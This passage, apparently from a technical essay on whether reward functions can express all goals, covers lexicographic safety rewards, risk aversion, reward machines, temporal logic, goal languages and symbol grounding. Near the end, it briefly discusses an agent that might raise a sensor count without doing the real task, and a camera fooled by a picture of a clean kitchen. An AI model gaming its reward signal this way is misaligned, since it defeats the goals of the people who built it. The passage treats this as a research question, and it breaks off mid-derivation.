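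This requires the designer to sort the policies in advance, and there may be millions of them. The limits also allow any mixture of acceptable policies. In the task of using a different tool in each room, a robot that picks broom or mop at random at every step has the same average returns as a coin toss between the two acceptable policies. It therefore meets every limit that both policies meet, even though it uses the same tool in both rooms half the time.

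### Safety before everything else

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, preferences that satisfy the other three axioms still have a utility function, but its values are lists of numbers. To compare two lotteries, we compare the averages of their first numbers. If those are equal, we compare the averages of their second numbers, and so on, as in alphabetical order. This ordering is called *lexicographic*.

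Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues describe a natural case where two numbers are enough. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome, the disaster, is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among the safe lotteries satisfy continuity, the first number is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the average utility with disaster counted as 0.

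Suppose the robot can clean along the top of the stairs for a utility of 10, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling, or keep away from the stairs for a utility of 1. Cleaning along the stairs is worth (−0.001, 9.99) and keeping away is worth (0, 1), so the robot should keep away. It should keep away even if the chance of falling were one in a billion.

If past events don't affect what the owner wants next, she can build these pairs up step by step. Suppose a step is worth r, and what follows it has a probability p of disaster and a second number v. The whole is then worth

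(−p, (1 − p)·r + γ·v)

The robot's reward for the current step counts only if no disaster follows, because a fall cancels the value of the cleaning already done. For example, with r = 1, p = 0.1, v = 4 and γ = 1, the pair is (−0.1, 4.9).

Agents with lexicographic rewards behave much more like ordinary reward maximisers than agents with limits on averages do. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, such an agent has a policy that needs no randomness or memory and is best from every starting state. With a limit on an average, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best memoryless policy may depend on where the agent starts. They trace the difference to independence, which lexicographic preferences satisfy and constrained ones don't.

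Their proof assumes that each number in the list has a discount below 1. The safety number has a discount of 1, since a fall tomorrow counts as much as a fall today, so the proof doesn't directly cover safety-first tasks. For a task with a fixed number of steps, though, planning backwards from the last step gives a similar result if the state includes the time left.

They also compare the approach with alternatives on a task where an agent has to reach a target on the far side of an unsafe area. The lexicographic agent goes around the area. An agent that is penalised for risk cuts through if the shortcut saves enough distance, and an agent with a risk limit cuts through if the limit is loose enough.

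Under strict priority, the second number rarely matters in practice, because two plans rarely have exactly the same risk. A robot that can only estimate risks might give up an evening's cleaning because of an error in the sixth decimal place. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives nobody would trade off may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

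### A sure 5 or an even chance of 11

Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a policy that always earns 5 and another that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher average, 5.5, so an ordinary agent chooses it, but many people would prefer the sure 5.

Economists model this preference with a utility function in which each extra point is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the points, the sure 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. Choosing by average utility satisfies all four vNM axioms, and if the agent receives its whole reward at once, the designer can set that reward to the square root of the points.

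When rewards arrive in several steps, she can't just take the square root of each. A reward of 4 followed by one of 5 totals 9, which is worth 3, but the two square roots add up to 4.24. To get the right total, she would have to give a reward of 2 for the first step and 1 for the second. If the 5 came first, she would have to give 2.24 for it instead of 1. The reward she gives for a step therefore depends on earlier rewards, so it isn't Markov.

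Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2 generalises this. Suppose two Markov rewards, with the same fixed discount factor γ of at least 0.5, put all endless sequences of states and actions in the same order of return. Then their returns, G₁ and G₂, satisfy

G₁ = b·G₂ + a, with b above 0

A designer can multiply the return by a positive constant or add a constant to it, but can't transform it nonlinearly. These changes don't affect how an agent treats risk. This rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the square root and the logarithm.

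The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those the environment makes impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, the state reveals the whole history, so the designer can transform the return however she likes. But she would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might stop working if the environment changed.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. Suppose γ is 0.1 and three actions, always available, earn 0, 0.3 and 1. All later rewards together are worth at most about 0.11 now, so the first action that differs between two sequences decides which has the higher return. Changing 0.3 to 0.7 doesn't change the order of the sequences, but no stretch or shift turns one set of returns into the other. The condition matters little in practice because designers typically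 set γ to 0.9 or more.

It matters more that the theorem holds γ fixed. If the discount can vary from step to step, as Bowling and colleagues allow, a Markov reward can carry one kind of aversion to risk. Take the utility function u = 1 − e^(−αG), where G is an undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and α sets how strong the aversion is. For a step t with reward r, followed by a history h,

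u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)·u(h)

This is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem, with a new reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr). With α at 0.2, the sure 5 is worth 0.63 and the gamble 0.44, so the agent chooses the sure 5. It doesn't need to remember how much it has already won, because under this utility function past winnings don't affect its preferences between gambles.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that, for undiscounted tasks with a fixed number of steps, linear and exponential utilities are the only utilities, and so the only attitudes to risk, that dynamic programming can handle without extra memory.

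### Remembering the running total

Bowling and colleagues give a simple case in which an agent has to remember its past rewards. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its goal is a high average total, with a penalty for variance, which measures how widely the totals spread. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance.

| Second choice | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Score |
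|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| The opposite of the first reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best by choosing the opposite of what it first received, so it has to remember what that was. For every Markov reward, there is a best policy that depends only on the current state, so no such reward makes the right policy the only best one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom and suggest adding the missing information to the state. If the state records the first reward, the designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite.

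That repairs this example, but no amount of memory will produce a reward that ranks all policies by a goal with this variance penalty, because the goal violates independence. Under the same penalty, a sure 3 scores 3 and a sure 1 scores 1, while a coin toss between 3 and 1 scores 2 − 4 = −2. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 1 to a coin toss that never yields less than 1 and may yield 3.

For goals that do amount to an average utility of the total reward, one extra number can replace the whole history. Ávila Pires and colleagues call it the *stock*, and update it at every step:

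c_{t+1} = (c_t + r_{t+1})/γ

When γ is 1, the stock is the running total plus the starting value the designer chose. When γ is below 1, the division keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. In the earlier example, with no discounting and a starting stock of 0, the agent's reward at each step can be the square root of the new stock minus the square root of the old one. This gives the required rewards of 2 for the first step and 1 for the second.

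The starting stock can also set a target. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and its goal is to finish with a stock as close to 0 as possible. It should collect three apples if it starts at −3 and two if it starts at −2. One agent can then learn many tasks that would otherwise each need a separate reward. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any score they chose from a range.

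Researchers first used the stock for a risk-averse goal called *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. If we average the worst half, the sure 5 scores 5 and the gamble scores 0. The designer can find the best policy by choosing a suitable target and minimising the average shortfall below it. But the suitable target depends on the environment and the starting state, so this method finds the best policy but does not give one reward that ranks all the others.

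Ávila Pires and colleagues set out when planning with a stock is guaranteed to work.

| Goal for the total reward | Fixed number of steps, no discounting | Fixed number of steps, discounting | Endless task, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay close to a target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest average over the worst outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smallest squared distance from a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
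| Best chance of exceeding a target | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Best chance of exceeding a target by a set margin | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In endless tasks, an agent can procrastinate. Suppose that at each step it can wait and receive a reward of 0 or leave and receive a reward of 1, and its goal is any total above 0. Discounting shrinks the reward for leaving late but never to 0, so waiting one more step never seems to put the goal out of reach, and the agent may wait forever.

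The stock does not help with goals that limit an average or penalise variance. If one option is at least as good as another from every starting situation, step-by-step planning needs it to remain at least as good when the starting situation is chosen at random. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that planning can fail without this condition, and both kinds of goal violate it. The stock can also take very many values, and the agent has to learn what to do at each one.

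### Is reward enough?

These results bear on the public dispute over *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence can all arise from maximising one reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves. Silver and colleagues distinguish this proposal from Sutton's hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals, but they also remark that a single reward can represent risk-averse utilities and weighted combinations of objectives.

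Theorem 1 shows that they are right about weighted combinations. They are also right about risk-averse utilities if the reward may depend on the history, which their definition of an environment allows. Theorem 2 shows only that a Markov reward with a fixed discount is usually not enough for such utilities.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that intelligence has to balance conflicting objectives, and that agents should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had described multi-objective problems as special cases of a general problem. Vamplew and colleagues argue that the single reward is the special case, because it is a list with one entry. They are correct about the mathematics, but an agent with a list still needs a rule for combining the rewards when they conflict. If that rule satisfies the vNM axioms, the result is one number again.

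Their stronger arguments concern how to build agents. An agent that has learned how well each policy cleans and how quiet it is can change its behaviour immediately when a baby arrives and quiet matters more, while an agent that has only seen the combined number has to learn again. The first agent can also report which trade-off it made. In one of their examples, a parrot flies into an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. If the system tracks these objectives separately, it can detect that it hasn't learned the right trade-off and ask a person or shut down safely.

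These are good reasons to keep objectives separate during training, even when a suitable single reward exists. *Reward is Enough*, a set of McGill University course slides on Silver and colleagues' paper, suggests in its subtitle that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better slogan. That wording leaves open whether a goal has to be one number.

Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and company, and the value the brain assigns to food rises with hunger. They accept that brain regions may use a common currency, but say its exchange rates keep changing. This doesn't rule out a single reward, because the state can include how hungry the animal is. Hamidi and Deacon concede this, though they also think biology counts against the hypothesis.

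Their own argument, that drives are conditions to satisfy, depends on modelling drives as limits on averages. Meeting such limits may require an animal to randomise, for instance by foraging half the time. But an animal dies when its actual temperature crosses a lethal limit, whatever its average across the lives it might have led. A utility function over histories can represent that lethal limit by giving a low score to every history that ends in early death. Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that an agent with a stock for each bodily variable can aim to keep them all near their targets. The biological argument works better for an animal that has a fixed limit on its average risk, and it isn't obvious that any animal does.

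Hamidi and Deacon add evidence that individual dopamine neurons carry different error signals, and that artificial agents with several competing "selves" outperform agents with one reward in changing environments. This suggests that separate signals help an agent learn, but it doesn't show whether one number could have ranked the same behaviour.

### Are the excluded goals coherent?

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal that breaks the axioms isn't a proper goal. Bowling and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that constrained problems "do not always respect our notion of 'goals and purposes'", and that the additional expressive power Miura describes requires violating at least one axiom.

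The reply is convincing for limits on averages. Suppose the agent in the four-history example tosses a coin. Tails leads to RR, and for heads the agent can plan either A or B. Before the toss, B is the better plan, because the chance of RR keeps the average within the limit. If the coin lands heads, B breaks the limit by itself, so the agent now prefers to switch to A, even though its plan already allowed for heads.

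Many sensible limits that look like limits on averages are limits on totals. If a law caps the energy a taxi fleet uses in a year, the owner can treat the whole fleet's year as one history and score it by whether the total stayed within the cap. That goal satisfies independence, although the reward for one taxi depends on what the others have done.

The distinction also affects which goals count as measurable. An observer can calculate a total from one history, but she must estimate an average over all possible histories from many runs or calculate it from a model. A limit on such an average is therefore a doubtful example of a measurable goal, at least for an agent that acts only once.

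The reply is much weaker against safety-first preferences, which are complete and transitive, satisfy independence, and never lead an agent to abandon its own plan. An owner who refuses any extra risk of a fatal accident in exchange for cleaner floors may be too strict, but she isn't confused. Accidents and cleanliness can both be measured in each history, yet no single reward ranks all policies as she does. A very large penalty for accidents comes close and may pick out the same best policy, but it still allows a small enough extra risk in exchange for cleaner floors, which she rejects. If defenders call her goal incoherent because it violates continuity, they make the reward hypothesis true by definition.

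## Do memory, logic or programs give rewards more reach?

Many goals that a Markov reward can't express can be rewarded correctly by adding a little memory. For example, a robot that has to use a different tool in each room can be rewarded correctly if its state includes the last tool it used. Designing the memory by hand for every task is slow, so researchers have developed languages for describing goals that unfold over time, and ways to turn those descriptions into rewards.

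### A machine that tracks the task

A *reward machine* is a finite-state device that follows an agent's progress on a task and issues the rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, illustrate it with an agent that has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations, which here are potted plants. The machine consists of:

- a finite set of machine states, here "no coffee" and "has coffee"
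- an initial state, "no coffee"
- one or more terminal states, here "finished"
- a transition rule, which picks the next machine state from the current one and the latest events
- a reward rule, which picks the reward from the same information.

The events are symbols such as "coffee", "office" and "plant". A labelling function determines which of them are true at each step. Engineers nearly always write this function by hand, as Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) note in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*.

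| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Plant | Finished | 0 |
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Plant | Finished | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

Suppose the agent enters the office, leaves to get coffee and comes back. It earns 0 the first time it enters the office and 1 the second time, so the reward is not Markov if the state is only the agent's position. But if the state also includes the machine state, entering the office with coffee always earns 1 and entering without it always earns 0. The reward is then Markov, and any standard learning algorithm can use it.

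The number of combined states is the number of positions times the number of machine states. On a grid of 100 cells, the coffee task has 200 combined states before it finishes. If the agent also has to collect the mail, in either order, the machine needs four states (neither, coffee, mail, both), which makes 400 combined states. Collecting ten items in any order takes 2^10 = 1,024 machine states, or 102,400 combined states, while collecting them in a fixed order takes only 11, or 1,100 combined states. The number of combined states therefore depends on how much of the past matters to the task.

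Toro Icarte and colleagues lessen this drawback by giving the agent the machine's rules. When an ordinary learner walks into the office without coffee, it learns only that this earns nothing. An agent that has the rules can also work out what the same step would have earned with coffee, and learn from both cases. Combined with Q-learning, this method still converges on the best policy. Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each move between machine states. It can learn quickly but may settle on a worse route, because the agent heads for the nearest coffee even when coffee slightly farther away would make the whole trip shorter.

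A reward machine with one state can produce any Markov reward, and adding states lets it produce some non-Markov rewards, but not all of them. Suppose the agent should earn a reward whenever no coffee orders are outstanding. The machine needs a separate state for each possible number of outstanding orders. If there are never more than ten, eleven states are enough. If there is no maximum, no reward machine can produce this reward, because a reward machine has only finitely many states.

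### Goals in temporal logic

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for stating what a system must do over time. Engineers first used it to check computer systems. A formula combines statements that are true or false at each step, using "and", "or", "not" and four operators: G (always), F (eventually), X (at the next step) and U (until). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives formulas for three classic test problems.

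| Formula | Meaning | Task |
|---|---|---|
| G up | The pole is up at every step | Balance a pole on a moving cart |
| F goal | The car is at the goal at some step | Drive a weak car up a steep hill |
| F G up | From some step onwards, the pendulum is always up | Swing a pendulum up and keep it there |

Every endless history either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, and the agent aims to make satisfaction as likely as possible. This amounts to maximising the average of a utility function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so LTL goals satisfy all four vNM axioms. But as with the goal of visiting the kitchen infinitely often, an observer may never learn whether the agent succeeded. If the goal is "F goal", she can confirm success but never failure, since the car might still arrive later. If it is "G up", she can confirm only failure, and if it is "F G up", she can confirm neither.

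An ordinary discounted reward is a poor substitute for such goals. Suppose a car earns 1 for reaching the goal. It can take a short route, which ends in a ditch 10% of the time, or a safe route that takes 11 steps longer. The safe route is better under "F goal", because how long the car takes doesn't matter. But if γ is 0.99, the extra steps multiply the safe route's value by 0.99^11, or about 0.895, while the risk of the ditch multiplies the short route's value by 0.9, so the short route scores higher. A larger γ would fix this case but would fail if the safe route were long enough. A designer who doesn't know the environment therefore can't pick a γ that is sure to work.

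### Why experience may never be enough

Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee learning an LTL goal only if the goal is *finitary*, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether the agent has achieved it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but none of the three formulas in the table is. The guarantee is that, in any environment, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples it needs may depend on the required accuracy and confidence and on the number of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

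Their proof uses a pair of environments. In both, an agent is in a room and repeatedly chooses between two actions. One action has a small probability p of moving it to the goal, the other has the same probability of moving it to a dead end, and otherwise the agent stays in the room. The environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal. An agent that always takes the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always takes the wrong action never will.

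Until the agent has left the room at least once, it has no evidence about which action is right, so it can only guess. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ at 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues show that a similar pair of environments exists for every goal that isn't finitary. They also ran several published algorithms for LTL goals and found that all of them needed more samples as p fell.

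A discounted reward avoids this problem by giving distant success almost no value. If γ is 0.9, p is one in a million and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the right action has a value of only about 0.00001. An agent that guesses wrong loses almost no discounted reward, although it will never reach the goal.

The theorem does not rule out learning when the designer knows more. If she knows that no relevant probability is below one in a hundred, the lower bound in this example is only about 160 samples. She can also add a deadline. Finitary goals are the ones that an observer can always score by a known time, so they are measurable in the strictest sense. Yang and colleagues prove that every finitary goal is learnable. Their proof turns the goal into a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps, with extra memory in the state.

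### Translating logic into average reward

Instead of discounting, a designer can use the *long-run average reward*, which is the average reward per step as the number of steps grows without limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) asked whether this could express every *ω-regular* goal, a slightly larger class that includes every LTL goal. The ω-regular goals are the goals a finite automaton can check by looking at which of its states keep recurring.

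Maximising long-run average reward cannot express some goals if the reward is Markov. In one example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that makes one visit and then stays at home forever has the same average reward as a car that never leaves home, because a single trip doesn't affect an average taken over endless time. Any Markov reward that makes the first car's behaviour optimal therefore makes the second's optimal too.

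A reward machine with three states, "no visits", "one visit" and "more than one", solves the problem. It gives a reward of 1 at every step in the "one visit" state. A car that visits exactly once has an average reward of 1, however long it waits before going, and a car that never visits or visits more than once has an average reward of 0.

Le and colleagues prove that for every ω-regular goal there is a reward machine whose best policies under average reward are also the most likely to achieve the goal. The designer does not need to know the environment's probabilities. Roughly, the machine identifies loops of behaviour that would achieve the goal if the agent repeated them forever. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows a chosen loop and stops if the agent departs from it.

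If the designer doesn't know which moves are possible, the machine has to store every move it has encountered to work out which loops exist. Its size then grows exponentially with the number of different moves. With two places, two actions and three automaton states, there are up to 24 different moves, and so up to 2^24 (about 17 million) possible records. If the designer knows which moves are possible, the machine can be about as small as the automaton.

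The result applies only to the best policies. An agent that achieves the goal through a loop other than the chosen one may earn no reward, so these rewards do not generally rank all policies correctly, as Bowling and colleagues' test requires.

Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns the best policy "in the limit". It solves a series of discounted problems with increasing accuracy, setting γ to 1 − 1/k in round k. Round k fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the algorithm almost certainly fails only finitely many times, and from some round onwards every policy it produces is optimal. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' theorem because nobody can tell when the algorithm has reached that round.

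### Goals as programs

A program can do things that a reward machine can't, such as counting any number of outstanding coffee orders with a single variable. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) used programs to model goals that people make up for themselves. They collected single-player games that people had invented, along with their scoring rules, and represented each game as a program that computes a score from a record of play. They then built a model that writes new games. Human judges could not distinguish its games from human ones when the model drew them from parts of the program space that human games already occupied.

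This is good evidence that rewards can capture goals with a complex structure, such as a sequence of throws that counts only if the player has first built a tower. It is weaker evidence for Sutton's claim about all goals, because the study collected games that could be scored, so their goals were already measurable.

Programs are also harder to reason about. A learning algorithm can exploit a reward machine's small, fixed set of states, but a program's memory may have no such structure. If the language allows unlimited loops, no general method can check whether a program will ever return a reward.

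### Comparing the languages

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. One way counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The comparison is limited to policies that depend only on the current state.

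Five practical languages for specifying goals can each express a task that the other four can't. They are reward machines, LTL, long-run average reward, rewards with a bonus or penalty for how random the agent's choices are, and nonlinear functions of the expected return, such as how close it is to a target. Some languages, such as a direct ranking of all policies, can express everything that these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those more expressive languages is practical to optimise in general.

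Abel and Ho's similar table of goal languages lists average reward, temporal logic and reward programs as more expressive than Markov reward, and first-order logic, as used in classical planning, as no more expressive. By their reckoning, logic alone therefore adds no expressiveness, and the gain comes from being able to refer to time.

Two of these entries, long-run average reward and LTL, can't express everything Markov reward can, so they aren't "more expressive" in that sense. Suppose a robot's first action either cleans a floor or scratches it, and the robot then sits on its dock forever. A discounted reward can rank cleaning above scratching, but the long-run average is the same for both. Markov reward can also easily rank three policies as good, fair and bad. An LTL formula can't do this if neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, because each policy then either passes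 or fails.

| Goal language | What it can express that Markov reward can't | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Rewards that depend on a limited memory of the past | More states to plan and learn over |
| LTL | Conditions on endless histories | No guarantee from finite experience unless the goal is finitary |
| Long-run average reward | Goals for which no finite opening matters | Harder to compute, and no general guarantee from finite experience |
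| Reward program | Unlimited counting and complex scoring rules | Depends on the program, and may be very high |

Subramani and colleagues point out that the choice of language for expressing goals also matters when a system learns its reward from people. Paul Christiano and colleagues, for example, trained a simulated robot to do backflips using a reward learned from human judgements. Like many such methods, theirs scored each step separately, which assumes that a Markov reward can express what the judges want. Subramani and colleagues call for methods that can also learn goals expressed in other languages.

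### Different forms, same meaning

Abel and Ho propose that reward is the form of a goal and a preference over policies is its meaning. On this view, two different rewards can have the same meaning. They compare this to "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex", which differ in grammar but describe the same event.

Their main example is *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours, and gives herself a point for every minute she is faster than in her previous run. She could alternate between 250 and 240 minutes and collect ten points every second run forever, without getting closer to her goal. If she also loses a point for every minute she is slower, the gains and losses cancel.

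Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policies stay the same if the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for states. This is a discounted version of paying for each change in the score. In an endless task with bounded scores, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so shaping preserves the whole ranking as well as the best policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues use it to reward an agent for moving through the states of a reward machine, so that it gets some feedback before it finishes the task.

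Two descriptions of the same goal can still differ in how useful they are. Abel and Ho mention that "cook at home more" may be easier to plan for than "eat out less", because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. Similarly, a designer might prefer a formula because she can read it, or a Markov reward because it makes planning easy.

Combining goals is harder than translating them. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat wants a big cheese and a small one to the left of its path, and in another it wants the big cheese and a small one to the right. Averaging the best routes for these two goals sends the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones. To get all three cheeses, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

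### Should we remove the reward function?

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) argues that rewards make this kind of combination needlessly difficult. Its example is a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend. On the way, it must find a key to a mountain pass and drink often enough to stay alive.

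Ringstrom and Schrater object that a value, the expected sum of future rewards, mixes up what will happen with when. Suppose the badger earns 1 for reaching the honey and γ is 0.9. A value of 0.59 could mean a 59% chance of reaching it at once or a certainty of reaching it after five steps. A badger that will die of thirst in three steps needs to know which. They also say there is no known way to calculate separate values for the parts of such a task and add them up to get the value of the whole.

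They replace the reward function with two others. The *goal function* g gives the probability that an action achieves the goal in the current state, and the *constraint function* c gives the probability that it breaks no constraint. The best achievable chance of success from state x is then

κ(x) = max over actions a of [ g·c + (1 − g)·c · E[κ(x′)] ]

where g and c depend on x and a, and x′ is the next state. The agent either succeeds now without breaking a constraint, or neither succeeds nor breaks one and continues from x′. Among the actions with the best chance of success, it chooses the one that takes the least time on average.

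The agent also records the probability of each way a plan can end, including where and when. It can combine these records to predict the result of carrying out one plan after another. In one example, an agent earns a dollar each time it takes passengers from two hotels to the airport, and it needs ten dollars to get into a club. If it searches every sequence of 30 steps, with three options at each step, it must consider 3^30 sequences, or about 200 trillion. If it treats the whole taxi job as a single extra option, it must consider only 4^10, or about a million.

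Their equation for κ, however, has the same form as the one in Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem, with g·c as the reward and (1 − g)·c as the discount. For example, if an action has a 30% chance of achieving the goal and a 90% chance of breaking no constraint, its reward is 0.27 and its discount is 0.63. Maximising the chance of success therefore means maximising a Markov reward with a varying discount. This part of Ringstrom and Schrater's theory still contains a reward function, although they don't call it one. The rule for choosing the fastest of the equally safe plans does go beyond this reward, because it puts one objective strictly before another.

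Ringstrom and Schrater also propose that agents choose their own goals by seeking *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. A key, for example, is valuable because it lets the agent reach more possible futures. But the agent still picks the plan with the greatest expected gain in a single number. They stress that the agent does not receive this number from outside, but the reward hypothesis, as Bowling and colleagues interpret it, already allows an agent to compute its own reward.

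Ringstrom and Schrater's objection to values is stronger as advice about what an agent should store. A value is an average, so it loses information about events and their times, and an agent needs that information to fit many plans together. But the agent can keep records of events and times and still maximise a reward. Ringstrom and Schrater show how to calculate an ordinary value from their records, and how to recover similar records from a policy trained on rewards, although the recovery takes an extra step.

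Evidence also suggests that agents can combine symbols and still learn from rewards. Li and colleagues trained agents to interpret the individual symbols in a reward machine and use them to reward themselves on new tasks. In a simple grid world and a simulated robotics task, these agents learned behaviours that never appeared in the labelled data used to teach them the symbols. Their method combines symbols before it computes rewards, an order that Abel and Ho's rat example supports.

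Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their method can make agents too cautious, that the search through sequences of plans can still grow exponentially, and that they have not yet shown how best to switch between plans when outcomes are uncertain. In their full badger example, the chosen plan has only a 0.3 probability of success.

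## What connects the measured number to the thing the goal is about?

A reward machine for fetching coffee uses a labelling function to mark when the agent has the coffee. A program for the cleaning robot might give a reward whenever a variable called `room_clean` equals 1. If a programmer renamed the variable `x7` throughout, the program would run exactly as before, so something outside the program, rather than the variable's name, has to connect the number to the room.

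### A dictionary with no translations

The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked this question about the mind in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Some theories treat thinking as the work of a *symbol system*, which combines tokens by rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. We can interpret the tokens as standing for things, as we do with the words in a book, but we supply that interpretation. Harnad asked how the interpretation could belong to the system itself.

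Harnad's example is learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each entry explains unfamiliar characters using more unfamiliar characters. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on what they know about the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, and a pure symbol system is in that position. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) points out that a learner must get some words another way, probably through the senses, and can then learn the rest from definitions.

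The same is true of a reward program, where defining `room_clean` as "no dirt and no clutter" replaces one ungrounded symbol with two. The philosopher John Searle denied that attaching a sensor, the obvious way to end this chain of definitions, would give the symbols meaning. He had imagined himself in a room, following rules to produce perfect Chinese answers without understanding a word. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts his argument that cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". The paper adds that Searle in his room at least wants to learn Chinese, whereas a computer has no desires. If meaning depends on desires, nobody could give a machine its first goal by sending it a symbol that it has to understand.

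The owner of a cleaning robot knows what a reward of 1 stands for, but the robot doesn't have to, as long as the reward is 1 when the room is clean and 0 when it isn't. Harnad mentions a thermostat, which keeps the house warm and behaves as if it followed a rule about 70 degrees, although that rule appears nowhere inside it.

Harnad's more practical worry does apply to rewards. Defenders of symbol systems replied that symbols get their meaning by being connected to the world "in the right way", and he answered that finding the right way is almost the whole problem. He suggested adding a neural network that learns which features of an image reliably distinguish members of a category from anything that might be confused with them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad aimed his criticism only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle's also covers neural networks.

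The things a robot might mistake for a clean room depend on where it works. A network trained on photographs of clean and dirty floors can classify them correctly by detecting crumbs. That training would not teach it to distinguish a clean floor from a poster of one.

### Which parts of an agent need grounding?

Holtman addresses this connection for an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. He requires the model's predicted sensor readings to match the real ones for every state and every action the agent might take. This requirement ties both the readings and the actions to the world.

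A model can fit past data perfectly and still mispredict what an action will do. Suppose the robot's model is a giant table that records what happened after each situation it has met but leaves out the action the robot is considering. If the robot has always vacuumed dirty floors, the table predicts that a dirty floor will soon be clean even if the robot drives away. Holtman says that a preference for simpler models usually prevents this if the robot has enough data, especially if it sometimes acts at random.

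According to Holtman, reinforcement learning typically requires grounding only for the reward signal and the actions, and the rest of the agent can be a black box. The designer doesn't have to know whether anything inside the robot stands for "kitchen". This saves much work, but the connection between the reward and the goal then depends entirely on the device that produces the signal. Holtman suggests interpreting the reward function as a "reward signal detector", which computes a number from sensor readings.

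In Holtman's example, a sensor counts the paperclips leaving a factory and sends the count to an input register, a small memory location in the agent's computer, which the reward function reads. Holtman calls the resulting agent an "input register value optimizer". It may differ from a paperclip optimiser because it might find ways to raise the count without making more paperclips.

### The limit on what observations can reward

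Suppose the robot gets all its information about the kitchen from a ceiling camera. In case C the kitchen is clean. In case D the kitchen is dirty, but someone has already covered the lens with a picture of a clean kitchen. The picture is so good that, whatever the robot has seen and done so far, its next observation has the same probabilities in both cases.

If the robot follows a policy π, the probability of a history h = o₁a₁o₂a₂… in case C is

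P_C(h) = C(o₁) · π(a₁ | o₁) · C(o₂ | o₁a₁) · π(a₂ | o₁a₁o₂) · …

Here C(o₂ | o₁a₁) is the probability of the second observation given what came before. The formula for case D has the same π terms, because the policy is the same, and we assumed that the observation terms are equal. Every history therefore has the same probability in both cases. If f(h) is the total reward that some rule gives to the history h, then

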